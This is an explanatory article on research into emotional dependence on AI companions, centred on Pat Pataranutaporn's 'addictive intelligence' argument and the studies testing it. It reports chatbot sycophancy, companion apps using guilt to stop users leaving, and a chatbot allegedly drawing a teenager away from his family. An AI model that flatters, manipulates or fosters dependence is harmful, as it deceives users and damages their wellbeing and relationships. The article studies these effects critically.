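# Pat Pataranutaporn on emotional dependence on AI companions and how to respond to it

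## The argument that AI companions can be addictive

Since 2024, Pat Pataranutaporn has argued that AI companions can become addictive because they give people what they want, and that neither companies nor lawmakers are prepared for this. He is an assistant professor at the MIT Media Lab, where he studies how people and AI systems affect each other. He completed his doctorate there under Pattie Maes, a specialist in human-computer interaction, and the two now direct a research programme called Advancing Humans with AI. The lab also lists a 2026 Psychology of Technology Dissertation Award for his work on how people can flourish alongside AI.

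An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companies built Replika and Character.AI for that purpose, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT also becomes a companion once its user confides in it. The worry is that users will become emotionally dependent, meaning that they rely on a chatbot for emotional needs so much that they feel distressed without it or lose other relationships.

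Estimates of how many people have such a companion depend heavily on how the question is worded. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Only 4% used them for companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, 20% used them for emotional support and 7% for companionship, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

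*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a much higher figure, 27% of adult internet users. Anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months could be counted. Of that 27%, a fifth had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of online adults. The two surveys' results are therefore close when they measure the same thing. Self-reports may still underestimate companionship use. Shimabukuro (2026) describes a Stanford study of Character.AI users in which fewer than 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the service, while more than 80% of the conversations they donated involved seeking emotional or social support.

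### From an invented link to a lawsuit

Pataranutaporn traces the idea to his experience with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT. In the Ryan Institute on Complexity's podcast interview *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers* (2026), he recalls asking the model for something that did not exist and getting a link that led nowhere. He took this as the system pleasing its user rather than being accurate, and imagined a future product that did the same all day, much as social media shows people what they already like. The anecdote is weak evidence on its own, because a language model generates plausible text and could produce a plausible link even if nothing in its training favoured pleasing people.

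In *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, published in MIT Technology Review on 5 August 2024, Mahari and Pataranutaporn (2024) complained that public concern about AI focused on "subversion rather than seduction". Robert Mahari was then studying for a law degree and a doctorate at Harvard Law School and the Media Lab. He and Pataranutaporn used "addictive intelligence" to mean AI that hooks people by endlessly adapting to their desires, and argued that nobody yet understood the risk well enough to regulate it.

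Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, about six months before the essay appeared. The case became widely known only that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into an intense relationship and away from his family. Pataranutaporn learned of it from a journalist's email, which he told the Ryan Institute on Complexity came "a couple weeks" after publication. In a 2025 interview, Center for Humane Technology's *Echo Chambers of One*, he said it came a couple of months after. Interviewers tend to present the case as a prediction come true, but if Garcia's account was right, what he and Mahari described as hypothetical had already happened when the essay appeared.

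In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle her lawsuit against Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) states that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Garcia had argued for strict liability, under which a company is liable for harm even without proof of negligence. The case settled before a trial could test that theory or determine what part the chatbot had played.

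The case was still a turning point for Pataranutaporn. Until then he had mostly studied how AI could help people, for example through personalised lessons and chatbots that ask questions to sharpen someone's thinking. Afterwards he moved towards studying its psychological risks.

### Content without a human bottleneck

Mahari and Pataranutaporn begin their argument with the supply of content. TikTok learns what a viewer likes, but it can only pick from videos that people have made. Novels and television, which also raised fears of addiction, were limited in the same way. A generative model has no such limit because it writes new material on the spot to suit one person's taste.

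The description of AI as a source of endless tailored content is accurate, but it explains less about addiction than it first appears to. TikTok already holds more than anyone could watch, so removing the limit on supply changes little by itself. Any added pull would have to come mainly from how closely the material fits the person. The essay also never defines addiction or proposes a level of use that would count as one. It quotes a warning from OpenAI's then technology chief that AI could be "extremely addictive", but this is an executive's view rather than a measurement. When the Elon survey asked people it classed as companion users how much they would miss talking to AI about personal matters, 24% said a lot and 36% said not at all. These figures could fit a product that is harmless for most people and gripping for a few, but they don't fit the idea that endless tailored content hooks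 everyone who uses it.

To show that demand already existed, the essay cites its authors' analysis of a million ChatGPT interaction logs, which found sexual role-play to be the second most popular use. That ranking describes only the people whose chats were in those logs, and later data from OpenAI suggest a different pattern. OpenAI and the Media Lab studied use across the whole ChatGPT platform, covering what Pataranutaporn puts at about 40 million conversations. Maes told the Center for Humane Technology that a very small percentage of people talked to ChatGPT as if to a lover or closest friend. The two measures differ, since a person can write erotic fiction with a chatbot without feeling anything for it. But if sexual role-play ranked second across ChatGPT, that would be hard to reconcile with what Maes reports, and harder still given that about 2% of online Americans use AI for romantic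 chat. The essay's figure is therefore not a reliable guide to how people use general assistants. Maes expects the share of people who treat a chatbot as a lover or closest friend to be much higher on Replika and Character.AI.

### A mirror of the user's beliefs

Mahari and Pataranutaporn hold that AI has no personality of its own and reflects "whatever users believe it to be". Someone who expects or wants affection will write in a way that elicits it, and the result is an "echo chamber of affection".

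They were relying on an experiment that Pataranutaporn had run with Maes and others, reported in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023). The team recruited 310 people to try out a mental health chatbot for up to half an hour and judge whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, each person read one of three randomly assigned descriptions, which presented the chatbot as caring, as manipulative, or as a program with no motives. One group of 160 people used the same GPT-3 chatbot, and the other 150 used ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s that mostly turns people's statements back into questions. Within each group, only the descriptions differed.

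Most participants believed what they were told about the AI's motives, except those warned that it was manipulative. Zewe, in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, reports that 88% of those told the AI was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but only 44% of those warned of manipulation. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gives 24% for that last group. Both figures are under half, so Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* cannot be right that a majority in every group believed the description. The high percentages probably describe only GPT-3 users, because people told that ELIZA was caring rated its empathy at about 2 out of 7, according to the supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*.

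| Mean rating, 1 to 7 | Told "caring" | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3: want to talk to it again | 4.52 | 3.63 | 3.48 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| ELIZA: empathetic | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| ELIZA: want to talk to it again | 1.31 | 1.53 | 1.38 |

Participants were randomly assigned the descriptions they read, so the GPT-3 differences are good evidence that a sentence or two of description changes how people feel about a chatbot. The increased desire to talk again is the result most relevant to the essay's concern. People who read the caring description did not have longer conversations than the others, but a single session with a set task was unlikely to reveal a habit.

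There is weaker evidence for the loop itself, in which a warm user makes the chatbot warmer, which makes the user warmer still. The researchers scored the sentiment of each message with two standard tools. Among GPT-3 users who came away thinking the bot cared, its replies grew slightly warmer during the chat, but the trend was statistically significant on only one tool and narrowly missed significance on the other. The users' own messages showed no significant trend on either. When people came away thinking the bot was manipulative, both sides' messages grew more negative on both tools. The evidence for a loop is therefore clearest in conversations that became more negative, but few people had those. This analysis also grouped people by what they believed afterwards, not by what they had read, so a poor conversation could have caused the suspicion instead of resulting from it.

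The chatbot's own behaviour also matters. ELIZA barely responded to users' beliefs, which already shows that the technology makes a difference. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), a study of more than 2,000 conversations with 115 people, a model's warmth and its apparent grasp of the user's state of mind affected every perception the researchers measured, including closeness. But people found models that were friendly without being competent less human and more frustrating. Companies set these qualities, so "no personality of its own" is an overstatement, and Pataranutaporn has since moved away from that position. In the 2026 podcast he describes the chatbot's behaviour and the user's imagination as multiplying each other.

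In the essay, Mahari and Pataranutaporn call the mirroring "sycophancy". The word usually means a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of the users' interests. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024), a classification of psychological risks from chatbots, uses it narrowly, for a chatbot that "was overly agreeable", and lists human-like behaviour, excessive positivity and emotional attachment separately. Mahari and Pataranutaporn's definition covers most of these. It also counts a chatbot that turns cold because its user expects coldness as sycophantic, which is close to the opposite of what other researchers mean. The difference matters in practice because a company could train a model to disagree more often and still let it play the devoted lover. Pataranutaporn now uses the word to mean pleasing the user to the point of ignoring reality, which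 is near the common usage. In the Elon group, 35% reported this kind of sycophancy, saying their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

### Who profits from attachment

The essay's third step is that companies have reason to cultivate mirroring, even if it could arise by accident from how language models work. An engagement incentive is the commercial motive to maximise how long and how often people use a product. A dark pattern is a design choice that steers users into behaviour that serves the company instead of them, such as infinite scroll, which removes the point at which a reader would have stopped. Mahari and Pataranutaporn blame dark patterns for the pull of social media and expect the same incentives to produce companions that sell "hedonism as a service".

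This forecast relied on an analogy that is weak in one respect. A social network that sells advertising earns more from each extra minute of use, whereas a chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing more and has to pay for the computing behind every extra reply. Pataranutaporn partly conceded this, telling the Center for Humane Technology that people who pay for a service should, at least in theory, have control over it, though he doubted that would last. Maes answered that companies that charge subscriptions still have other motives. Conversations are valuable as data, and a chatbot that remembers past sessions becomes hard to leave because a rival would have to learn everything about the user again.

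Maes's reply is sound, but it describes a different incentive. Memory ties a person to one product without necessarily increasing the time they spend on it, and someone can be locked in to a chatbot they use for ten minutes a day. The two incentives are connected by the risk of cancellation. A subscriber who stops caring about a companion stops paying, so a company has reason to want attachment even where it has no reason to want long sessions. Many people also pay nothing, and companies could still make money from them through advertising. In the same interview, the host, Daniel Barcay, described how models could come to encourage heavy use without anyone intending it. He said that developers train models on human approval, and that if they also reward continued use, the models will learn whatever behaviour keeps people using them.

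Direct evidence of intent is scarce. Shimabukuro recounts that in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's parent, to explain how they make money from engagement. In the Elon group, 27% said their chatbot sometimes wants to keep them talking, but this is an impression and could arise simply because chatbots often end replies with a question.

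Experiments show that a chatbot's design can change people's feelings more reliably than their actions. For *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), researchers had 360 people discuss charitable giving with chatbots of differing personalities. The chatbot's personality affected people's emotions and their view of the chatbot but had no direct effect on what they decided to donate. The researchers did see signs of an indirect effect, in which a chatbot puts someone in a bad mood and the mood makes them more compliant. They called this a possible "affective dark pattern", though it is very different from seduction. The essay's example of how design can influence people is that they engage more with an AI modelled on someone they admire. The same technique can also be beneficial, and Pataranutaporn has used it to motivate students.

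### Relationships without give and take

Endless content, a companion that mirrors its user and a company that gains from attachment would together explain heavy use, but not why it is bad for a person who enjoys it. Mahari and Pataranutaporn take that objection seriously, and write that whom people love is none of the government's business. But they question how free the choice is when, for many people, the alternative to an AI relationship is no relationship. In their last premise, they argue that the harm comes from a companion asking for nothing. Its user gets used to taking without giving, and repeated use "may ultimately atrophy" the ability to deal with people who have wishes of their own. They suggest calling the result "digital attachment disorder".

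That phrase is the authors' own hedged conjecture, not a diagnosis, though it sounds clinical. Testing the claim would require measuring people's social abilities before and after long use of a companion, and they cited no study that had done so. People who already find others difficult may be the ones who turn to chatbots, and a single survey of users could not show which came first. The Media Lab's trial with OpenAI had the same problem with loneliness, and Maes said that cause and effect might go both ways.

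Users' reports give the premise little support. Gottfried and colleagues found that Americans most commonly say chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships. Even in the Elon group, 59% would rather talk with friends and family and 11% with AI, and 6% said their chatbot sometimes discourages them from talking to other people. Still, people are bad at noticing the slow loss of a skill, and those who prefer friends today could still be finding them a little more tiresome each year. In the podcast, Pataranutaporn cites a Stanford study in which sycophantic AI made human relationships seem more effortful. That is closer to the mechanism he has in mind, although people can find relationships more effortful without becoming worse at them.

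His own view of the premise has also become more conditional. The podcast's host cited *Her*, Spike Jonze's film about a man who falls in love with an operating system, and suggested that the man ends up better prepared for a human partner because the system disagrees with him, has its own aims and finally leaves. Pataranutaporn accepted that a companion could serve as practice for human relationships, but complained that today's chatbots do not push back and that companies have not designed them to let users go.

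## Whether companions relieve loneliness, and who is at risk

The best evidence in favour of AI companions comes from experiments led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 601 people recruited online to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-3, and others did the same after the researchers told them Jessie was human. The rest chatted with another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing.

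| How people spent 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| AI companion they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the companion reduced loneliness by about 7 points, as much as talking to a person did. Both effects were modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The human partner was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the experiment did not compare a companion with a friend. The companion's advantage over YouTube is uncertain because loneliness also fell in the YouTube group, by an amount that narrowly missed statistical significance. The team excluded about half its recruits, mostly because they failed a confusing question about the survey, but got the same results with them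 included.

In another experiment, people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely throughout. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's summary of a talk by De Freitas, adds that the relief lasted only if people kept using the chatbot and that the loneliest people benefited most. Much of the benefit came from feeling heard. A chatbot instructed to be caring helped people more than a general assistant did.

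Users' own accounts also tend to be positive. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members for people in relationships with AI. About 25% of the posts described a clear net benefit to the writer's life, 3% described a net harm, and 12% mentioned feeling less lonely. One member with borderline personality disorder wrote that talking to people was exhausting and that talking to the AI left them more energy for human friends.

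The eight-to-one ratio is not an estimate for users in general. People who lost interest in a companion, or were hurt by one, have little reason to join a forum that exists to support such relationships. Reddit also gave the researchers only the top-ranked posts, the ones other members liked most.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, they found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. They measured loneliness with 20 questions about how people generally feel, whereas De Freitas and colleagues compared feelings just before and after a chat. The two results could both be right if a chat eases loneliness for a while but doesn't make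 people less lonely in general. The trial was too small to rule out a slight lasting effect in either direction.

Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether people had formed a habit. Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who replied had kept playing, but only 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting. Evidently, not everyone who tries a companion becomes addicted. However, these participants took up Replika because a researcher paid them to, and people who seek out a companion may respond differently.

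### Heavy use and loneliness

Pataranutaporn thinks that short use of companions may do some good, that heavy use is associated with more loneliness and dependence, and that the outcome depends on the combination of person, model and pattern of use. He told the Center for Humane Technology that researchers therefore have to study people and AI as a pair, because each changes how the other behaves. His experiment on people's beliefs about a chatbot had suggested this mutual influence.

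His main evidence on heavy use is a trial the Media Lab ran with OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics (such as what they were grateful for), impersonal topics (such as how history shaped technology) or anything they liked.

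Participants filled in four questionnaires. The emotional dependence questionnaire measured how much they felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it. The problematic use questionnaire measured compulsive use that interfered with their lives. The table shows how final scores differed between people who used the chatbot more and those who used it less, adjusted for their starting scores.

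| Outcome | Scale | Average at first measurement | Difference per standard deviation of extra daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | +0.04 |

All four differences are statistically significant but small. The difference in loneliness is about 4% of the normal spread between participants. The difference in dependence is larger, about a seventh of the spread, but most people began near the bottom of that scale. Use that counted as heavy in this trial was also light by the standards of companion apps. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the highest figure was 28, so the trial offers no evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

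Making chatbots more humanlike or conversations more intimate had mixed effects. People who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. These advantages shrank with heavier use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy text users. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for advice and decisions, whereas Mahari and Pataranutaporn had described dependence that develops through affection.

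### Why the trial cannot show that heavy use causes loneliness

Random assignment makes groups alike on average before an experiment begins, so a later difference between them probably comes from what the researchers varied. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the mode and topic of the conversations, but not how long they lasted. Everyone had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and the heavy users chose to spend more time on it. They may have had less to do in the evenings or fewer friends to call, and might have become lonelier over the month even without a chatbot.

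Adjusting for each person's loneliness at the start solves part of this problem, but it doesn't account for anything that happened later. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. In the results, that person would look like a heavy user whom the chatbot had made lonely. To test heavy use directly, researchers would have to assign some people to ten minutes a day and others to an hour.

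The adjustment for time also weakens the comparison between voice and text. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and text users for 4.4, so the mode changed how long people talked. Comparing voice and text users with equal minutes therefore loses the balance that random assignment created. Dropout may have upset that balance further, since fewer than 40% of the 2,539 people who enrolled are in the final sample.

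The trial also cannot show that light use helps. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every participant used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the change.

Pataranutaporn went further when he described the trial to the Center for Humane Technology in 2025. He said that people who used the chatbot for shorter periods became less lonely, and that the benefit faded once they "pass certain threshold". Fang and colleagues report no threshold. They fitted straight lines to the data, which assumes that every extra minute has the same effect, so their method could not have found one. They did find that voice loses its advantage over text as use increases, but that is not a point at which chatbots start to do harm. A threshold would imply a safe daily limit, and the trial gives no basis for setting one.

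Maes was more careful in the same conversation, saying that cause and effect might go both ways. She described a loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots and then see even less of others. The trial's results are consistent with that loop, but the trial did not test it.

OpenAI and the Media Lab also studied ordinary ChatGPT users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional exchanges, and very heavy use was again associated with signs of dependence. Pataranutaporn gave the Center for Humane Technology a figure of about 40 million conversations, but this is probably a slip, as the paper reports roughly 36 million classifications, several for each conversation.

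Comparing the two studies shows how much self-selection can matter. On the platform, where people choose between text and voice, most signs of emotional conversation were three to ten times as common in voice chats. In the trial, where the researchers assigned one or the other, text conversations were more emotional. People may pick voice when they already want an emotional conversation, and use text for work. If self-selection can reverse the apparent effect of voice, it could also produce much of the apparent effect of heavy use.

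### Similar use, different outcomes

Surveys of people who already have companions cannot separate cause from effect either, but they show how varied those people are. For *Chatbot Companionship* (2025), Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 people who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. People who had longer sessions were slightly lonelier, with a correlation of 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match. How often people used the chatbot was not significantly related to loneliness.

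Session length was no longer significantly linked to loneliness once Liu and colleagues controlled for other characteristics. Neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, was the strongest predictor of loneliness, followed by having few friends and relatives to turn to. Controlling for other characteristics is often a fair way to test whether a link is real, but here it may hide part of the effect, because one of those characteristics was problematic use. Long sessions could make people lonelier by becoming compulsive, and the analysis found some support for this indirect effect.

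They then sorted the users into seven groups. "Fulfilled dependent users" (18% of the sample) and "lonely moderate users" (14%) both scored high on problematic use. The first group had the longest sessions and below-average loneliness, and its members said chatbots had improved their dealings with people. The second group was very lonely and socialised little.

This supports Pataranutaporn's claim that the same habit can suit one person and harm another. It also calls the word "dependent" into question, since a questionnaire can class someone as a problematic user when their life is apparently going well. But the groups are not natural types. They scored just below zero on a standard test of separation, which means that people were on average slightly closer to a neighbouring group than to their own. People were also surveyed only once, so the results can't rule out that fulfilled users later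 become lonely.

### Unplanned attachment and grief over updates

Many people on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI say they never meant to find a partner. About 10% of the posts described a relationship that grew by accident out of practical use, such as a work project, and 6.5% described looking for a relationship. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally", which is too strong. More than 80% of the posts fell into neither category, and the two categories differ by less than four percentage points. A language model labelled the posts, and a second model agreed with it only moderately. The figures also do not show that almost half of such relationships begin by accident.

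A study that followed users over time gives better support to the idea that people drift into companionship with chatbots. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship at the second survey, even after controlling for their earlier companionship use. But about a quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots altogether.

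A company can break a user's attachment to a companion by changing the product. About 17% of the Reddit posts were about coping with model updates and loss. When a companion no longer sounded like itself or had lost its memory of them, members wrote as if they had been bereaved. One who lost access for a week wrote that "it felt like my heart was ripped from my chest". ChatGPT was involved far more often than Replika or Character.AI, so many of these people were grieving changes to a general assistant that OpenAI had not designed as a partner.

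Such distress is a sign of emotional dependence, which 9.5% of the posts acknowledged outright. But grief alone does not show that an attachment was unhealthy, since people also grieve for friends and pets. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a 2026 paper in which De Freitas similarly argues that reliable support can be good for people, but that attachment can become dysfunctional when a companion responds inconsistently, for instance after an abrupt update.

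De Freitas also argues that users feel a sense of duty to companions, because companions appear to have feelings that the user must look after. According to the HBS AI Institute, an audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when people tried to end a conversation, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. This is stronger evidence for the engagement incentive than Mahari and Pataranutaporn had in 2024. It also complicates De Freitas's results on loneliness, since an app can comfort people and still make it hard for them to leave.

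### Time with other people

Companions might make people lonelier, most obviously by taking up time they would have spent with other people. Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford and other universities have looked for this effect in two studies of Character.AI users. In the earlier study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026, people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they disclosed more about themselves. Confiding in other people usually goes with closeness and well-being, so confiding in a chatbot may not bring the same benefits. The researchers also say that the cause could run the other way, with unhappy people seeking out chatbots and having more to confide.

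The one-year follow-up study was better suited to telling these apart, but did so only partly. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. People who kept up their use reported lower well-being, and their spending less time with others in person accounted for most of this link. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as companions displacing human contact.

The researchers asked about time spent with people only in the second survey, so the data cannot show whether Character.AI use displaced it. Heavier users spent less time with people at the end, but that may have been true from the start. Someone who moved to a new city, lost touch with friends and turned to Character.AI for company would fit the same pattern. The associations were also small. When the researchers estimated people's use between the surveys, the link with well-being weakened the closer the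 estimate came to their use at the start. A cause should come before its effect, so this gives some reason to doubt that use was driving the decline in well-being.

Even so, this study lasted longer than the trials and followed people who had chosen a companion for themselves. At the start, they typically used it for around half an hour a day, more than the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial. This study's results point in the same direction as that trial's, and neither found that sustained use leaves people better off. Companions can ease loneliness for a short time, but there is no good evidence yet that they reduce it over months.

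### Who is most at risk

People who are already lonely or have few others to rely on seem most likely to be at risk. In Liu and colleagues' survey, the three loneliest groups made up 39% of users and were the most likely to want companionship or emotional support from a chatbot. This doesn't establish that companions harm them more than other users. De Freitas found that lonely people gained the most in the short term. Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 participants who showed signs of vulnerability, such as poor mental health or low self-esteem, with 47 others. The vulnerable participants did not report a greater effect of Replika on their social lives, but with so few people, the study could have missed a real difference.

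Fang and colleagues looked for warning signs in their data. People who attached easily to others, or who avoided their own emotions, were lonelier at the end of the month. Those who had used companion apps before, or who trusted the chatbot more, became more dependent. The researchers treat these findings as leads for future work because they did not control these traits experimentally and so could not show cause and effect. Trust is especially hard to interpret because they measured it only at the end, when dependence could already have increased it.

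Two of their findings are better supported because the researchers assigned the conversation topics and chatbot voices. Among people who socialised little to begin with, those given personal topics socialised even less by the end. People whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender to their own were lonelier and more dependent, by about 0.16 points on each scale. That difference is larger than the one associated with heavy use, but no other team has yet replicated it.

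Much less is known about teenagers, whose cases have caused the most alarm. Roughly three-quarters of US teenagers have used an AI companion, according to a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, and Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died. The MIT and OpenAI trial, the Replika trial and both surveys of companion-app users recruited only adults, and r/MyBoyfriendIsAI does not admit anyone under 18.

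## Designing, testing and labelling companions

Pataranutaporn wants companions that disagree with their users, ask them questions and help them get on with other people. He borrows the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that every augmentation is also an amputation. A calculator, for example, speeds up sums but can leave its owner unable to do them without it. Pataranutaporn told the Ryan Institute on Complexity that designers should look for a middle ground, with tools that also train the skill they assist. For companions, that skill is dealing with people, so a user who moved on to human relationships would count as a success.

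MIT Media Lab's *AI Nutrition Label*, a website for the public, illustrates sycophancy with the example of a student who wants help answering a classmate's criticism. A sycophantic chatbot tells the student that their explanation is excellent and to ignore the classmate. A better one asks which part the classmate questioned and offers to check the reasoning together.

### Asking instead of telling

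The main evidence for asking questions comes from an experiment on reasoning. For *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave 204 people short arguments about divisive subjects and asked whether each conclusion followed from the reason offered. One group had no help. A second had an AI system that was always right and explained whether the argument held up. A third had a system that turned the same information into a question, asking whether the conclusion followed. The group that got questions spotted more of the flawed arguments than either of the others, probably because a question makes people work through the argument, whereas they can skim or distrust an explanation.

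Pataranutaporn hopes people will gain a lasting skill, but the experiment measured only how well they reasoned while the AI was helping them. In 2026 Rani, Danry and colleagues reported that talking to an AI made people believe less misinformation but did not make them better at recognising it on their own.

Confiding in a companion is also very different from judging arguments. De Freitas and colleagues found that much of a companion's benefit came from feeling heard, and someone who is upset may not feel heard by a chatbot that keeps questioning them. The evidence against flattery is more direct. The label's website cites a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in which sycophantic AI made people's real-world social interactions less satisfying. That is a reason to make companions less sycophantic, but it doesn't show that companions that push back would improve users' relationships.

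### Whether a chatbot should say "I"

Pataranutaporn and his colleagues disagree about how human a chatbot should seem. Maes told the Center for Humane Technology that a model should never speak of its own beliefs or feelings. Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies people's relationships with technology, objects even to a chatbot's use of the word "I". Pataranutaporn says she calls it the chatbot's original sin because it suggests a person.

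Pataranutaporn finds this interesting but would not go as far. He told the Ryan Institute on Complexity that people role-played and invented worlds long before AI, and that he doesn't want to take that away from them, provided they can tell they are in a fiction and can leave it, as they can leave a cinema. He objects when people lose track of the fact that it is fiction, or when a chatbot uses the fantasy to make them act against their will.

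But people can know that a companion is fictional and still be unable to leave it. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI know that their partners are software, yet some grieved when an update changed those partners. Regular reminders that a chatbot is not human would do little to help them. Maes's rule is easier to enforce, since a tester can search transcripts for claims about feelings, but it would also forbid harmless characters in games and stories.

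Pataranutaporn sets stricter limits for children. He watched a lot of television as a child and made imaginary friends of the characters, while his parents chose the programmes and talked to him about them. He thinks an AI character could also encourage a child's imagination, as long as it is never sexual, carries no advertising and does not steer the child towards anything harmful. He also wants developers to test such characters rigorously, because a model easily slips out of its role. Parents can watch a television episode in advance, but a chatbot writes new lines for every child, so they would have to rely on the testing.

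### Neural transparency

Many people now design companions themselves. They do so by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tried to show people what personality their instructions would produce before they started chatting. The method uses a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For a trait such as empathy, it works as follows:

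1. A language model writes five pairs of opposing instructions, one telling a chatbot to be compassionate and the other to be detached. It also writes 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job.
2. The chatbot's model, a small one called Llama-3.2-3B, responds to every situation under every instruction, which gives 400 replies. Another model checks that each reply shows the intended trait, and the researchers discard those that don't.
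3. The researchers average the activations for the empathetic replies and subtract the average for the unempathetic ones. The result, **b**, is a direction that points from "unempathetic" to "empathetic".
4. When a user writes instructions, the software takes the activations at the end of them, **a**, and calculates how far they lie along that direction: *s* = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖.
5. The software rescales the scores so that traits are comparable and draws them as a circular chart, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

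Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If **b** is (3, 4), its length is 5. Instructions with activations of (2, 1) then score (2×3 + 1×4) / 5 = 2, which predicts an empathetic chatbot, while activations of (−2, −1) score −2, which predicts an unempathetic one.

To check the scores, the researchers had a model write instructions that asked for each trait at five strengths. The scores followed the requested strength closely for empathy and toxicity. For sycophancy, the trait most relevant to Pataranutaporn's argument, the requested strength explained a little over half of the variation in the scores, and for hallucination it explained about a third. A close match shows that the score reflects what the instructions ask for, but it doesn't show how the chatbot will behave in a long conversation.

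Karny and colleagues then asked 80 US adults to design a companion for emotional support, predict its traits and chat with it for ten minutes. Participants' predictions differed significantly from the chatbots' scores on 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated.

In MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn said that people had "incorrectly predicted its personality" on those 11 traits. That is too strong, because the researchers compared the predictions with activation scores, not with the chatbots' behavior. The researchers also acknowledge that the way they converted people's ratings may have made the errors look larger. For every trait, people who predicted more of it tended to have chatbots that scored higher on it, so they were not simply guessing.

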